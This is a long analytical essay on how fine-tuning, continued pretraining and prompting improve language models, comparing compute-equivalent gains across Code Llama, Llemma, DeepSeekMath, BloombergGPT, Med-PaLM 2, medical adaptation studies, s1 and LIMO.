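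The researchers showed a model some human-written puzzles and had it write new ones. The model made 128 attempts at each new puzzle. The researchers kept the shortest correct solutions, at most eight per puzzle, and fine-tuned the model on them. The first round produced 25,000 puzzle-solution pairs. The improved model then produced a million, and the researchers fine-tuned on those for one epoch. They did this with three open GPT-Neo models of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters.

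For the smallest model, this training improved the score more than switching to the largest model did. The largest model used 22 times as much pretraining compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of more than 22. They estimated that the training took 0.04% as much compute as pretraining, based on 100 million tokens of puzzles and 260 billion tokens of pretraining data. The datasets that the GPT-Neo models wrote had only 65 to 74 million tokens, which makes the share just under 0.03%.

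Generating the puzzles probably took more compute than training on them. A million solutions, with at most eight per puzzle, require at least 125,000 puzzles and 16 million attempts. If an attempt averages 30 tokens, generating all the attempts takes as much compute as training on 160 million tokens. Attempts at puzzles that the model never solved add to this. Even with ten times as much generation, the total would stay below 1% of pretraining compute.

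The bound of 22 comes from a comparison with models not fine-tuned for code, and Davidson and colleagues note that the gain over a stronger baseline would be smaller. The scores also allow 100 attempts per puzzle. With that many attempts, the 2.7-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of the test puzzles before fine-tuning and 20.6% after training on its own puzzles. Training on a small set of solutions to human-written puzzles raised the score to only 10.5%, so practice with the format explains at most a minor part of the gain.

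Haluptzok and colleagues also had Codex write a million puzzles and solutions. The 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 21.5% after training on Codex's unchecked solutions and 38.2% after training on solutions checked by the interpreter, so checking accounted for more than half of the 30.7-point gain. Checked solutions from Codex, the stronger model, raised the score nearly 18 points more than checked solutions the smaller model wrote itself.

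The training probably made the model more reliable at things it could already do, since the model had written every solution itself and the interpreter only picked out the correct ones. Most of the improvement came from the first round of 25,000 pairs. If those pairs were as long on average as those in the later data, they contain about 1.6 million tokens, or 0.0006% of the pretraining tokens. The second round had 40 times as many pairs but added little, and the researchers stopped there because generating more would have been too expensive.

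### The claim that fine-tuning costs under 1%

Ten of the surveyed techniques involve fine-tuning, if the two entries for Minerva count as one. By the survey's estimates, seven of them needed less than 1% of pretraining compute. The exceptions are Orca at 2.5%, a method for looking up stored text at up to 3.3%, and Minerva at 10%. "Typically" is therefore fair for the survey as a whole. But Minerva is the only one that continued pretraining on a large corpus from one domain, and it needed the largest share. Minerva's actual shares ranged from 3.3% to 21%, and Codex's was a third, so the 1% figure does not apply to this kind of specialisation.

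Summaries of the survey simplified its result. On Epoch AI's website, Davidson and colleagues write that some enhancements match a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute for under 1% of the cost. The same page later gives the cost as under 10% in all cases and often under 0.1%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that the 16 methods generally need less than 1% of pretraining compute and improve capabilities about as much as a fivefold increase in it. This pairs a typical cost with a typical gain, but the survey found that techniques with larger gains tended to cost more, either in fine-tuning or in use.

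### Weaknesses that the survey acknowledges

Davidson and colleagues point out that the definition assumes compute-optimal models, and the PaLM models were not compute-optimal. By a rule of thumb in their paper, the optimal amount of training data for PaLM 540B's compute budget was about 3.2 trillion tokens, four times what it was trained on. With a better split between parameters and data, the same compute would have produced a stronger plain model, so the published comparison overstates the gain. But PaLM 8B was trained on about twice as many tokens as was optimal for its budget by the same rule, which on its own would make the estimate too low.

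They tested how much the choice of model family matters by re-estimating the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. With PaLM, the CEG was above 9 on many tests. With newer models from Anthropic, which they expected to be less undertrained, it was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. Those tests were also less mathematical, so the drop isn't due to the model family alone. On the eighth test, the larger model did worse than the smaller one without chain-of-thought prompting, so the calculation gave a CEG of 0.05, even though the prompting raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

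The choice of tests can also inflate a CEG. The highest value in the summary table, above 3,900, is for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human demonstrations and RLHF. That value is based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what the training was designed to increase. The same training brought no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in any single estimate, but think the estimates together are informative about the typical benefit. Averaging reduces random errors, but most of the problems they list bias the estimates upwards, so even the typical figure is probably too high.

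### Later estimates

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024) extended the survey to cover how fast such gains accumulate. Lifland, Becker and Campos wrote it for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks. They first used their judgement to adjust each CEG to an imagined average task. They lowered the CEG for self-generated puzzles from 22 to 5, because few tasks allow automatic checking, and kept Orca's at 10. They left Minerva out of their table and described its result on MATH as unrepresentative.

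To combine different types of enhancement, they counted the largest gain in full, raised the next to the power of 0.6, the one after that to 0.36, and so on. The total grew about tenfold a year. The 0.6 was a guess, and other values they considered defensible gave growth of fourfold to fortyfold a year. Experiments support the idea that combined gains are smaller than the product of the separate gains, at least for changes to pretraining. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, multiplying the separate gains from several design changes gave 21.7-fold, but the changes together produced a 7.9-fold gain.

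Lifland and colleagues also estimated the gain from OctoPack, a method of fine-tuning on dialogues and records of code changes. Using an S-curve for HumanEval, they found that the CEG varied about twentyfold between models, from about 4 to about 80. By the end of the project, they thought the CEG had "serious flaws" and advised future researchers to focus on trends in the scores themselves.

The estimates from 2025 concern other kinds of training. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied S-curves to models that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained to reason at length before answering. Its central estimate was a CEG of about 10 on mathematics and science tests, with a range from 1 to 100. The extra training probably took less than 20% of the original compute. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only about half of the gain, on a logarithmic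 scale, came from training, and the rest came from letting the model write answers 10 to 20 times as long.

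## Open specialist models and the general models that overtook them (2023 to 2024)

Minerva and PaLM were closed models, so outsiders could judge Minerva's extra training only from published scores. From 2023, several laboratories released specialist models whose base models were also public, so anyone could run both on the same test. In code and mathematics, the specialists greatly outperformed their base models after extra training that used 2% to 50% as much compute as the base model's own training. In medicine, the same method added almost nothing, and in finance, a general model soon beat a specialist on most shared tasks.

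### Code Llama and Llemma

Meta built Code Llama from Llama 2, a family of general models trained on 2 trillion tokens, only 80 billion of them code. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) trained three sizes on another 500 billion tokens, and later a 70-billion-parameter version on 1 trillion. The mix was 85% code, 8% writing about code and 7% ordinary prose. They included the ordinary prose to help the models retain their understanding of natural language.

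In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) then trained Code Llama further on mathematics. Their corpus, Proof-Pile-2, held 55 billion tokens of research papers, web pages and mathematical code. They say they trained the smaller model on 200 billion tokens, but that seems to be the planned length. Numerical errors ended the run after 42,000 of 48,000 steps, or about 176 billion tokens.

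The shares below count all of the base model's earlier training, which for Llemma includes Code Llama's 500 billion tokens.

| Model | Base model | Added tokens | Compute share | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | Llama 2 | 500 billion | 25% | HumanEval | 12.2% | 33.5% |
| Code Llama 13B | Llama 2 | 500 billion | 25% | HumanEval | 20.1% | 36.0% |
| Code Llama 34B | Llama 2 | 500 billion | 25% | HumanEval | 22.6% | 48.8% |
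| Code Llama 70B | Llama 2 | 1 trillion | 50% | HumanEval | 30.5% | 53.0% |
| Llemma 7B | Code Llama | 176 billion | 7% | MATH | 4.5% | 18.0% |
| Llemma 34B | Code Llama | 50 billion | 2% | MATH | 12.2% | 25.0% |

On Python problems, the smallest Code Llama roughly matched the largest Llama 2, which had ten times the parameters and the same number of pretraining tokens. The small model's compute-equivalent gain was therefore about 10, or 8 after counting the compute used for the extra training. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, mostly Python, raised HumanEval scores by four to seven points at each model size.

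Much of the small model's gain was new ability. Llama 2 7B solved 44.4% of HumanEval problems at least once in 100 attempts, and Code Llama 7B solved 85.9%. Llama 2 70B could already solve 87.0% within 100 attempts, so most of the 70B model's 22-point gain at one attempt could come from solving them more reliably.

Llemma 7B beat Code Llama 34B, which had no additional math training, on both MATH and GSM8K. Its compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore about 5 or more, with math training making up a 7% share of compute. Some of the improvement came from answering in the right format. On 32 questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam, Llemma 7B scored 53.1% and Code Llama 7B scored 9.4%. Code Llama's score was far below random guessing, largely because it often failed to end its reasoning with a valid answer.

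Azerbayev and colleagues also tested Llemma on Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Lean was very scarce in training data. One large public code collection held 322 megabytes of it, compared with over 700 gigabytes of Python. Llemma 7B proved 26.2% of a set of competition and undergraduate theorems in Lean, compared with 20.5% for Code Llama 7B and 23.4% for a method built on GPT-4. The GPT-4 method searched for proofs differently, so that comparison is loose, but a 7-billion-parameter specialist could at least compete with the strongest general model of 2023 at proving theorems in Lean.

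### Whether a general starting point helps

Code Llama benefited from starting with a pretrained model, whereas the Codex team had found that starting from GPT-3 did not improve the final model. Rozière and colleagues trained an identical 7B model from scratch on the same 500 billion tokens. It ended with a loss that Code Llama had reached with 240 billion fewer tokens, and the gap was still widening.

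Four differences could reconcile the results:

- Llama 2 had already seen 80 billion tokens of code, nearly as many as Codex's whole fine-tuning run, whereas GPT-3 had seen little.
- Llama 2's pretraining was almost seven times as long as GPT-3's.
- Prose and writing about code made up 15% of Code Llama's training mix, and a model that already knows English has a lower loss on those parts from the start.
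- Meta's researchers compared training loss at a fixed budget, while OpenAI's judged the finished models. Codex also learned faster when it started from GPT-3, so a comparison partway through its training would have favoured GPT-3 too.

Dataset size can't be the explanation, because Code Llama trained on more code than Codex, and the 2021 transfer law predicts that pretraining matters less as data grows. For a 7B model at that point in its training, the law predicts that text pretraining is worth about 4 billion tokens of code, but the measured value is 240 billion. The law doesn't account for code already in the general data, so it is a poor guide here.

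Even so, starting from Llama 2, which had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, saved only 240 billion tokens of training on code. As with Codex, starting from a general model saves compute only when someone has already trained that model.

### How DeepSeekMath mined the web

Minerva's corpus had 17.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The Chinese company DeepSeek looked for more in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, describe a search that repeats in rounds:

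1. Start with a seed collection of known mathematical pages. The team used OpenWebMath, an existing set that also formed part of Llemma's corpus.
2. Train a small, fast text classifier on 500,000 pages from the seed and 500,000 random pages from the archive.
3. Remove duplicates from the archive, which leaves 40 billion pages. Score and rank the pages with the classifier, and keep the highest-ranked. The team chose the cut-off by training models on different amounts, and kept 40 billion tokens in the first round.
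4. Group the archive by website. If the classifier has already picked over 10% of a site's pages, treat the site as mathematical. People then mark which parts of it hold mathematics, such as the questions section of MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians.
5. Add the missed pages from those sections to the seed, retrain the classifier and search again.

The fourth step is there because a classifier trained on one collection mostly finds pages that resemble that collection. After four rounds the team had 35.5 million pages, containing 120 billion tokens. It stopped there because it had already collected nearly 98% of them by the end of the third round. The team also removed any passage that shared a run of ten words with a test such as GSM8K or MATH, which catches copies but not paraphrases.

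To compare this corpus with older ones, the researchers trained a general model with 1.3 billion parameters on each for 150 billion tokens. The model's MATH score rose from 3.0% to 13.6% with the new corpus, 11.2% with Proof-Pile-2 and 8.9% with OpenWebMath. The smaller corpora were at a disadvantage because they were repeated many times during training. But the new corpus was already ahead at 50 billion tokens, when Proof-Pile-2 had been used only once.

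MathPile, a collection of mostly arXiv papers, raised the score only to 3.3%. Shao and colleagues conclude that arXiv papers do not notably improve results on these tests, although they made up nearly half of Minerva's training data. MathPile has only 8.9 billion tokens, so the model trained on it about 17 times. Larger models may also benefit more from research papers.

### A 7-billion-parameter model against Minerva 540B

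DeepSeekMath 7B started from one of the company's code models and trained on 500 billion more tokens. The new mathematical corpus supplied 56% of them, and the rest were code, arXiv papers and ordinary text. According to *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), the code model was itself a general model trained on a further 2 trillion tokens. Including the general pretraining, the mathematical run probably used well under 25% of the total training compute.

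| Test | DeepSeekMath 7B | Minerva 540B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| MATH | 36.2% | 33.6% |
| OCWCourses | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| MMLU-STEM | 56.5% | 63.9% |

DeepSeekMath scored higher than Minerva 540B on school and competition mathematics with one seventy-seventh of the parameters, and its mathematical training run used about a quarter as much compute as Minerva's. It scored lower on the two tests of wider scientific knowledge, where a larger model benefits from being able to store more facts. The comparison doesn't show how much the new corpus contributed, because the two models also differ in their base models and in nearly two years of progress in training methods.

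The mathematical training did not weaken the model's programming ability. Its HumanEval score went from 40.2% to 40.9%, probably because a fifth of the added tokens were code. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 42.9% to 54.9%.

Shao and colleagues started from a code model because they believed that training on code improves mathematical reasoning. In an experiment with the 1.3B model, training on 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion of mathematics gave 15.3% on MATH. General text followed by mathematics gave 14.4%, and mathematics alone gave 13.1%. The results came in the order they expected, but the differences are small given that the two-stage runs used almost four times as many tokens as the run on mathematics alone.

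The team then fine-tuned DeepSeekMath on 776,000 problems with worked solutions, which raised its MATH score by more than ten points to 46.8%, though some of the problems came from MATH's own training set. The fine-tuning ran for 500 steps of 256 sequences, each up to 4,096 tokens long, and used about a thousandth of the compute of the earlier mathematical training run.

General models were catching up. In the same comparison, the general model Mistral 7B scored 14.3% on MATH, about the same as Minerva 8B, and 40.3% on GSM8K, more than twice Minerva 8B's score.

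### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

The financial data company Bloomberg trained its own model from scratch. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) combined 363 billion tokens of financial text, including news and company filings, with 345 billion tokens of general text. They trained a 50-billion-parameter model on 569 billion tokens from this mix in about 53 days, using 512 A100 chips. Because there was no base model, the model has no compute share in the usual sense.

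BloombergGPT beat open models of its time on four of five public financial tasks, and its lead was far larger on Bloomberg's internal tests. In classifying whether a news story was good or bad for a company's investors, it had an F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones, of 80. The best of three rivals scored 21. Random guessing among the three possible labels would score about 33 or more, so the rivals were probably not performing the task as intended, and the gap exaggerates the difference in financial knowledge.

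Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the five public tasks. The last column of the table gives scores for older, much smaller models that other researchers had trained for each task. Scores are F1 except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small task-specific model |
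|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named target | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Questions about earnings reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests. Li and colleagues copied BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, so the prompts and some of the test questions differ, but the 33-point gap on earnings reports is too large for those differences to explain. Scale is a likelier reason. GPT-4's training took around 90 times as much compute as BloombergGPT's, according to the estimate that Davidson and colleagues used.

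Neither study shows what the financial text added, because nobody trained the same 50-billion-parameter model without it. GPT-4's win is evidence against building a mid-sized financial model from scratch, but it doesn't show whether financial training would have improved GPT-4. The small models beat GPT-4 on headlines and names, so a small model trained on the exact task could still outperform a far larger general one.

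### Med-PaLM 2 and a better prompt

Google built the best-known medical specialist models. It made Med-PaLM by adapting the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM already trained to follow instructions, using examples prepared by five clinicians. For Med-PaLM 2, Google fully fine-tuned the newer PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions styled on the US medical licensing exam, compared with 67.6% for Flan-PaLM.

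Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tried to beat it using GPT-4 without further training. Their method, Medprompt, first finds the five questions in the benchmark's training set that are most similar to the test question. It then shows GPT-4 these questions with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them earlier, keeping only reasoning that led to the correct answer. Finally, it asks the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and takes a majority vote.

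GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA this way, making 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. It beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight of the nine tests in the study and tied on the other, though one of the wins was by a single question out of 500. The researchers had set aside a fifth of the questions until the end to check that they hadn't fitted the method to the tests. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those and 90.6% on the rest.

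With an ordinary prompt of five fixed examples, GPT-4 had scored 81.4% on MedQA and trailed Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine tests, so which model ranked higher depended on the prompt. GPT-4 also scored higher on MedQA when the examples in its prompt used explanations it had written itself (86.9%) than when they used the ones experts had written for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%).

Medprompt does use specialist data, drawing prompt examples from thousands of medical questions with known answers instead of training on them. This requires longer inputs and five answers per question, but Med-PaLM 2 needed no less compute to run, since it made as many as 44 calls per question. As in finance, though, the two models came from different companies and had different pretraining, so we can't tell from the result how much medical fine-tuning adds to a given model.

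### Medical models against their own base models

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared each of seven open medical language models with the exact model its developers had started from, using 13 sets of medical exam and research questions. The medical models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the developers had continued pretraining on articles from PubMed, the main public archive of medical research.

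Language models are very sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so the researchers tuned the prompt separately for each model. They tried up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples, and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant.

With three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. The largest OpenBioLLM, built on Llama 3 70B, won 31% of its comparisons and lost none. BioMistral, built on the fairly weak Mistral 7B, won 46% and also lost none, while BioMedGPT lost 92%.

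Many of the losses probably came from formatting. When the researchers restricted each model's output to the letter of an option, the share of losses fell to 14.7% and ties rose to 74.1%. The medical training had apparently made some models worse at presenting an answer without removing much of their medical knowledge. Wins stayed near 11%, so formatting did not explain the lack of improvement.

Jeong and colleagues also showed how earlier studies could have reached more favorable conclusions about medical models. In tests without examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4% of fair comparisons. They won 70.5% when both models received the prompt that suited the medical model and any difference in score counted. Two equally good models would each win about half the time under that rule, so the apparent advantage was smaller than 70.5% suggests, and it came almost entirely from the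 method of comparison.

A larger version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), covers ten medical language models and adds questions about real clinical notes. With three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons with their base models on these questions and lost 56.7%. The researchers also fine-tuned both the medical and base models on each test's own training questions. After that, the medical models averaged only 1.6% higher accuracy on exam-style questions and showed no advantage on clinical notes.

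### Why mathematics gained and medicine did not

Some of the contrast comes from how fair the comparisons were. Azerbayev and colleagues compared Llemma with its true base model, but they gave both models the same fixed prompts, which could have favoured Llemma. Nori and colleagues cite work in which changing only the prompt moved GSM8K scores by more than ten points. Llemma's gains on that test were 22 and 26 points, so an unfair prompt could account for part of them but probably not all. The gains in medicine were small enough to vanish once the comparison was fair.

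The larger reason is how much of the domain was already in the base model's training data. Llama 2's pretraining data was 4% code, and the added training multiplied the amount of code it had trained on by about six. But PubMed is public and easy to collect. Wu and colleagues' breakdown of the Pile, GPT-J's training set, lists about 21 billion tokens of full PubMed articles and 3.5 billion of abstracts. Continued pretraining on PubMed may often have repeated text that the base model had already trained on.

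Base models have probably seen few clinical notes, however, because hospitals keep them private. The medical models still did no better on notes. Their developers had mostly trained them on published articles, which have little in common with doctors' shorthand, so the added data didn't contain what the base models were missing.

### Domain data moves into general training

General models caught up partly because their developers began training them on the same kind of data as the specialists. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) lists Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 among general models that reach the state of the art in coding without specific training on large code corpora. This is misleading for Llama 3. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (Majdoub and Ben Charrada, 2024) notes that Llama 3's pretraining included four times as much code as Llama 2's. If the baseline is Llama 2's 80 billion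 tokens of code, Llama 3 was trained on about 320 billion, not far below the 425 billion in Code Llama's specialist run.

Majdoub and Ben Charrada tested five open models on repairing over 4,000 faulty programs. Llama 3 70B fixed 58.6% and Code Llama 70B fixed 44.0%, but Llama 3 had trained on five times as many tokens in total and so had used much more compute. DeepSeek-Coder 33B, which had trained almost entirely on code from the start, fixed about 66% with roughly a sixteenth of Llama 3 70B's training compute, so training a specialist was still the more compute-efficient way to get a good debugging model in 2024.

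In medicine, the compute argument had already shifted toward general models, and a developer who adapted an older model could end up behind a newer general one. The general Llama 3 8B ranked above Meditron 70B, a medical version of Llama 2, on a public leaderboard of medical tests. Pretraining Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took slightly less compute than pretraining Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion, before counting Meditron's medical training.

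Many developers now add domain data in a stage called mid-training, between broad pretraining and fine-tuning. They cut back ordinary web text, raise the share of code, mathematics and other selected material, and usually lower the learning rate as the stage proceeds. This puts the best data near the end of training, when the model is less likely to forget it. Shao and colleagues had already trained DeepSeekMath in much the same way, starting from a copy of the code model saved just before its learning rate fell and mixing general text and code into the mathematics.

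This reduces how much a later specialist can gain. Code Llama's training run raised the total amount of code Llama 2 had been trained on from 80 billion tokens to 505 billion, a factor of 6.3. The same run on a base model already trained on 320 billion tokens of code would raise the total by a factor of 2.3. If coding skill grows with the logarithm of that total, the gain would be less than half as large for the same compute.

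Mid-training also changes how compute is counted. A developer who trains the base model on 500 billion tokens of mathematics counts them as pretraining, so their compute moves from the numerator of the compute share to the denominator. Anyone who then fine-tunes that model on a little more mathematics can report a tiny share and a high score, although most of the ability came from the developer's earlier training.

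## A thousand reasoning traces: s1 and LIMO (2025)

In early 2025 two research teams reported large gains in competition mathematics from fine-tuning on a thousand examples or fewer. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's general instruction-following model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1,000 problems and raised its score on the AIME 2024 exam from 26.7% to 50.0%. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 800 problems and reached 63.3%. These gains are in accuracy, whereas LIMA's thousand examples had mainly improved the style of a model's answers.

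Each example included a long reasoning trace, the written steps a model produces before its answer. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1, introduced in September 2024, to produce such traces. The s1 and LIMO teams instead used distillation, in which a student model trains on another model's outputs. Other companies' reasoning models wrote the traces, and Qwen learned to predict them token by token.

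### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

The s1 team gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems from websites, and another 12,000 from MATH. The rest included science olympiads, old AIME papers and 182 questions from Stanford's qualifying exam for doctoral students in statistics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace and a solution for each question. The team then reduced the pool in three stages:

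1. **Quality.** Removing failed requests to Gemini left 54,116 questions, and removing badly formatted ones left 51,581.
2. **Difficulty.** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct tried every question, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the attempts. The team dropped any question that either model solved, which left 24,496.
3. **Diversity.** Claude sorted the questions into subjects such as geometry and thermodynamics. The team repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it. Questions with longer traces were much more likely to be drawn, since each was twice as likely as the next longest.

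The random draw supplied only 616 of the 1,000 problems. The team took the other 384 directly from sources it considered high-quality. According to the selection algorithm in the appendix, these were AIME and GPQA questions that Gemini had answered correctly, plus correctly solved MATH problems with especially long traces. The team tested s1 on AIME, GPQA Diamond and MATH, so 38% of the training set came from the same sources as the tests, though the team excluded the test questions themselves.

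### The compute share of 26 minutes

The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and the team trained on them for five epochs. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, so the compute share is

(4.7 million × 5) ÷ 18 trillion ≈ 0.00013%

Qwen2.5-32B has 32.5 billion parameters. By the 6 × N × D rule, fine-tuning took 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations and pretraining 3.5 × 10²⁴.

Estimating from the hardware gives a higher share. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the chips would have done 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.0003% of pretraining. The two estimates agree if the chips ran at about 19% of peak, which is plausible for a short run on texts of uneven length. The run used about seven H100-hours, which would cost around $20 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

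The s1 run processed twice as many tokens as LIMA's, but as a share of pretraining compute it was only about a sixth as large, because Qwen2.5 was pretrained on 13 times as many tokens as LLaMA.

### Scores with and without budget forcing

MATH-500 in the table below is a sample of 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
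| s1, fine-tuning only | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Fine-tuning enabled the model to solve seven more of the 30 AIME problems. Budget forcing added two more without further training, by controlling how long the model reasons before it answers. To shorten the reasoning, the team's software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning stage, so the model has to give its best answer so far. To lengthen it, the software blocks that marker and inserts the word "Wait". In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and starts to end its reasoning. After "Wait" is inserted, it rereads the question, recounts and finds three.

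The last row of the table combines scores from different settings. The AIME score comes from inserting "Wait" up to four times, which lowered the MATH-500 score to 92.2%, slightly below the score with no forcing. Muennighoff and colleagues state that s1 beats OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. That figure is relative and includes budget forcing, and the absolute difference is 12 points on AIME, or fewer than four problems.

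Muennighoff and colleagues presented budget forcing as a way to reproduce o1's test-time scaling, the rise in accuracy as a model reasons for longer. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of the rise in s1's curve comes from cutting answers short at low token limits. With a limit of 500 tokens, the model guesses prematurely on many problems, and accuracy recovers as the limit rises. Models never trained on long traces, including the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, showed the same pattern.

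Lengthening the reasoning gave inconsistent results. When Wu inserted "Wait" more than four times, s1's score went up and down because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. After one "Wait", the original Qwen2.5-32B repeated its answer in about 86% of cases. Wu's criticism of the scaling curve is convincing, but it does not affect the 50.0% that s1 scored without budget forcing.

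### Which thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues tested their selection method by training the same model on other subsets of the pool. In this comparison, every model could use up to about 30,000 tokens of reasoning when tested.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1's 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | about 33% | 90.4% | 59.6% |
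| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The model trained on the full set of 59,000 examples solved one more AIME problem than the model trained on s1's 1,000, but its training took 394 H100-hours instead of seven. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full set, so the experiment can't show whether the other 58,000 examples helped.

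Selection made little difference on MATH-500, where every set of a thousand traces tested raised the score from the original model's 84.0% to above 90%. On AIME, s1's selection did much better than the alternatives, which Muennighoff and colleagues attribute to combining quality, difficulty and diversity. Another possible reason is that s1's thousand contained more old AIME questions. These make up 1.5% of the full pool, so a random thousand would include about 15, but the s1 team added every one that passed its filters and that Gemini had solved. No experiment in the paper separates the two explanations.

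### LIMO and its baselines

Ye and colleagues searched much more widely for difficult problems. They started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and removed any that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small specialist model, solved within four attempts. A stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then made 32 attempts at each remaining problem. They kept the 2,125 problems that the stronger model solved only one to three times.

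Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, wrote solutions to these problems. The team scored each solution on its length (30%) and its use of checking words such as "verify" (20%), tentative words such as "perhaps" (25%), and connectives such as "therefore" (25%). They took the best solution to each problem, then kept the 800 with the highest scores. Training ran for 15 epochs.

The LIMO paper has two versions. In July 2025, a new dataset of 800 examples replaced the original 817, according to the project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). The AIME 2024 score rose from 57.1% to 63.3%. The results below are from the newer version, in which the team trained the same Qwen model on each dataset.

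| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5% | 59.2% | 25.8% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2% | 80.6% | 42.9% | 58.3% |
| LIMO, 800 examples | 63.3% | 95.6% | 70.7% | 78.1% |

LIMO's abstract compares its 63.3% on AIME with 6.5% for "previous fine-tuned models". The 6.5% is the score of a model trained on NuminaMath, which did worse after training than before. LIMO scored 46.8 points higher on AIME than the original Qwen. The abstract's "45.8% absolute improvement" across many tests is also measured against the NuminaMath model. LIMO's average is 28.2 points higher than the original Qwen's.

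Both gains are still large, but the comparisons with bigger datasets are less reliable. The NuminaMath model's 25.8% on GPQA is about what random guessing among four options would give, so training may have damaged its ability to present an answer. The OpenThoughts model's scores are also odd, at about 50% on AIME, like s1's, but only 80.6% on MATH-500, where s1 scored 92.6%. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up open reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* reports that a model trained on the same 114,000 examples outperformed existing reasoning models with public training data, so the LIMO team's training run probably got less out of that dataset than it could have.

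LIMO's results don't support a strict reading of "less is more" either. The model scored 57.5% on AIME with 400 examples, 63.3% with 800, and 69.6% with 2,000. Ye and colleagues describe diminishing returns beyond 800, but any flattening is slight, since the score rose 5.8 points from 400 to 800 examples and then about 4.8 points per doubling up to 2,000.

### What was already in Qwen2.5

The two teams explain their results similarly. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason is already present after pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues propose that a few well-made demonstrations are enough if the model already has the necessary knowledge and has room to write out its reasoning.

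LIMO's best evidence for this is a comparison of two generations of Qwen. The team fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 800 examples. It reached 9.2% on AIME and 65.2% on MATH-500, compared with 63.3% and 95.6% for Qwen2.5. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. Size also mattered, as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 2.5% on AIME after the same training, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored 68.3%.

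The compute shares of s1 and LIMO leave out the mathematical training that Alibaba had already given Qwen2.5-32B. The original model already solved around 80% of MATH-500. By comparison, Minerva 540B solved 33.6% of MATH after a run that used about 18,000 times as much compute as s1's fine-tuning.

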